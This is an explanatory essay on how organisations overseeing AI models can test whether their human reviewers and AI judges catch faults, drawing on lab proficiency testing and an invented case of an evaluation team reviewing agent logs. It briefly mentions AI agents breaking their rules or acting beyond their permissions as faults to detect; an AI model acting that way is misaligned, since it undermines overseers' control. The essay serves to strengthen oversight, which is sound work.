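If an AI judge rejects 12% of a system's outputs, accepts 95% of the good ones and rejects 80% of the bad ones, the system's true failure rate is about 9.3%. If the judge accepts only 92% of the good outputs, the true failure rate is about 5.6%. An overseer whose experts had labeled 200 outputs couldn't reliably tell those two judges apart, so using the AI judge to label thousands more would make the estimated failure rate look more precise than it is.

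*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy. Its method estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, using a small set of outputs labeled by humans and a much larger set labeled only by the judge. It keeps the judge's estimated error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods. A version that treated the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains where human labels were scarcest. The method can produce more accurate estimates from the same number of expert labels, but it still requires people who can produce those labels.

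### What happens when organizations test their reviewers

Experts can be surprisingly bad at finding planted errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. Each paper had between 418 and 522 reviewers, who found on average only 2.6 to 3 of the nine errors. An overseer that had assumed its qualified reviewers would catch most major errors would have been badly wrong.

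Laboratories have a lot of experience with such tests. In proficiency testing, a laboratory analyzes samples whose correct results the organizer knows. *CAP/ACMG proficiency testing for biochemical genetics laboratories* summarizes ten years of results from laboratories that test for inherited metabolic disorders. Depending on the test, their sensitivity was 88% to 93% for analysis and 82% to 91% for interpreting the results. They did worse when the abnormality was subtle, and a minority of laboratories made most of the errors. An average score could likewise hide a weak reviewer or a field in which the overseer is weak.

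Most of these tests are open, meaning the staff know which samples are tests. In *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing*, Peterson and Gaensslen (2001) reviewed studies comparing open tests with blind ones, in which the samples look like ordinary work. In drug testing between 1973 and 1980, laboratories gave correct answers on 36% to 60% of blind samples and 100% of open ones. Later studies mostly found much smaller gaps, and in an evaluation of HIV testing for the US Army the corresponding scores were 99.6% and 100%. Peterson and Gaensslen think better technology and higher standards probably explain the improvement, though some of the studies may have been too small to detect a difference.

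A blind DNA test has been estimated to cost 7 to 50 times as much as an open one, so an overseer could run open tests regularly and add a few blind ones. Comparing the results would also help explain poor performance. Reviewers who do badly on both tests probably lack the skill or a good method. Those who do well only on the open test are more likely to be overloaded or complacent, and training would not help them much.

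The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public crime laboratory, tested its analysts blind by mixing mock cases into their ordinary work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory's quality division submitted 973 mock cases between 2015 and 2018, aiming for about 5% of the caseload. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of them and had recognized 51 as tests, some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer. The laboratory gave a gift card to anyone who spotted a test and charged a dollar for a wrong guess. It used the analysts' reasons for suspecting a case to make later ones more convincing.

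The division that prepares the cases is separate from the sections it tests. Hundl and colleagues suggest that a program like this needs at least two full-time staff. Two people would be a tenth of a 20-person evaluation team, so small overseers might do better to share a program.

All 901 results were satisfactory, but the blind tests exposed two weaknesses in procedure. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, so the laboratory added another check. An open test of drug analysis would probably not have included the box. This is a reason for an AI overseer to send planted faults through the whole process, including the step where a reviewer's objection is passed to the decision-maker.

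"Satisfactory" also needs a careful definition. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covers 51 of the laboratory's blind cases, in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases to see whether they came from the same gun. The examiners never declared a false match or ruled out a true one. But they called 225 of the 558 comparisons with a known answer (40%) inconclusive, including 74% of those where the items came from different guns. The laboratory had deliberately chosen hard cases, and it accepts "inconclusive" as the right answer when the evidence is poor.

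An overseer has to decide in advance how to count a reviewer's answer of "unclear" on a flawed safety claim. The answer is a miss if the overseer then approves the model anyway, and a success if it stops approval until the developer provides better evidence.

Testing alone doesn't fix weaknesses, so an overseer that doesn't act on its test results has little reason to expect improvement. *Performances and determinants of proficiency testing in clinical laboratory services*, a study of hospital laboratories in northwest Ethiopia, found that the failure rate fell from 40% in 2020 to 21% in 2022. The odds of failure were about seven times as high where a laboratory had not taken corrective action after an unsatisfactory result. The study can't show that the corrections caused the improvement.

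### Why the reviewers missed it

A low score shows that an overseer needs to improve its reviews, but not whether it should hire. To find out, the overseer can show its reviewers the faults they missed. If they understand a fault at once and say they never reached that page, they need more time, which an outside contractor might save them. If they read the page but didn't think to make the relevant comparison, a checklist or an AI assistant may be enough. If they still don't understand the fault after someone explains it, the overseer lacks the expertise and has to build or borrow it. Buying a report would be risky, because nobody on the staff could judge it.

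OpenAI's researchers did something similar when they looked into why their contractors had found fewer bugs than the AI critics. They attributed the difference mostly to short reviews, then to a lack of knowledge of the field, and then to the difficulty of the task. Hiring more people with the same habits would not have addressed the main cause.

### Signs of a shortfall in the organization

A planted-fault test measures a team on one occasion, but an overseer also needs to know whether its capability will last. To check, it can have its staff repeat a sample of its outside evaluations, including some in every field it outsources. The staff should reach their own conclusions before reading the contractor's. Houston's firearms section hides the first examiner's conclusions from the second in some cases, and in 8 of 40 such cases the two examiners disagreed at first. If the staff can't finish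 the repeat without the contractor's help, the overseer has become dependent on that contractor.

Recording every disagreement with an outside evaluator, and who proved right, also helps. The Houston examiners settled all eight of their disagreements by discussion, but they could have agreed on a wrong answer. Where possible, the overseer should settle disputes with something neither side controls, such as a fresh run of the test. Staff who prove wrong in nearly every dispute probably lack expertise. Staff who never disagree may be deferring to the contractor, especially if they also miss planted faults in the contractor's reports. If staff are usually right but managers follow the contractor anyway, the problem is the staff's standing in the organization.

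An overseer can easily estimate the effect of losing a key person if reviewers record their findings separately during a planted-fault test. Suppose a team finds 24 of 30 faults, but one person was the only one to find nine of them. Without that person, the team would have found 15, cutting its detection rate from 80% to 50%. Headcount would fall by one, which doesn't measure the drop in detection. The overseer can also run part of the test while that person is on leave, to see whether the others do better when they know they can't rely on a colleague.

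New hires can take the same kind of test every few months until they do about as well as experienced staff. Suppose this takes nine months, and people stay for two and a half years on average. A team of 20 then has to hire eight people a year, and about six of the 20 are still learning at any time. If the developer releases a new generation every six months, each new employee's first full review will be of a system that didn't exist when they were hired. One sign of a shortfall is that the number of people who can work unsupervised keeps falling even though every post is full.

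### A team of 20 and a new model

This case and its numbers are invented. A public evaluation team of 20 advises a ministry on whether a developer may release its models. Seven people work on cybersecurity, three on biology, and five on the logs that record what AI agents do. The other five are statisticians, lawyers and managers. The developer submits a new generation of models that can work alone for days, and the ministry wants an answer in three months.

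The team can check the developer's reported scores by rerunning a random sample of the tests. Three judgments are harder: whether the cybersecurity tests could have missed a dangerous ability, whether the biology tests could have, and whether the logs show the agent breaking its rules. In each area, the team expects about five important faults and can accept missing two, because only a few customers would get the model at first, so it needs to find 60%. To allow for chance, the team requires the low end of the 95% interval to reach 60%, which means finding at least 24 of 30 planted faults.

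| What the team judges | Found with the old model | Found with the new model | Found with the new model, without the best reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity tests | 27 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Biology tests | 25 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Agent logs | 25 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

The overall detection rate has fallen from 86% to 72%, but the decline is uneven. Cybersecurity is fine, biology depends on one person, and the log reviewers now miss half the faults.

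The director first suggests hiring more log reviewers, but new hires need nine months to become useful. So the team shows its reviewers the 15 faults they missed. The reviewers understand 12 immediately. They had read the relevant entries but hadn't compared each action with the permissions the agent had at the time. The team writes software that shows each action beside those permissions, then runs a new test with different faults. The reviewers find 22 of 30, much better than before but still two short of the target.

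The team borrows a biology specialist from a public health laboratory for a year to work alongside its strongest biologist, and will fill its next vacant post with another biologist. It moves one cybersecurity engineer to work on the logs and buys more of the routine cybersecurity testing from a contractor, but still does a fifth of that testing in-house.

The team then tells the ministry that it can judge the cybersecurity and biology tests, but not yet the model's unsupervised work. It recommends a limited release in which a person must approve every action with serious consequences. It also asks the developer to record the permission behind each action in a form that software can check, which would make much of the log review easy.

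The developer rightly objects that two faults out of 30 could be bad luck. A larger test can settle this. If the reviewers find 88 of 120 faults, their detection rate is still 73%, but the low end of the interval rises from about 56% to 65%, and the team can recommend lifting the restriction. If the next generation arrives before the test is finished, the team will have to start again with faults taken from the new model's mistakes.
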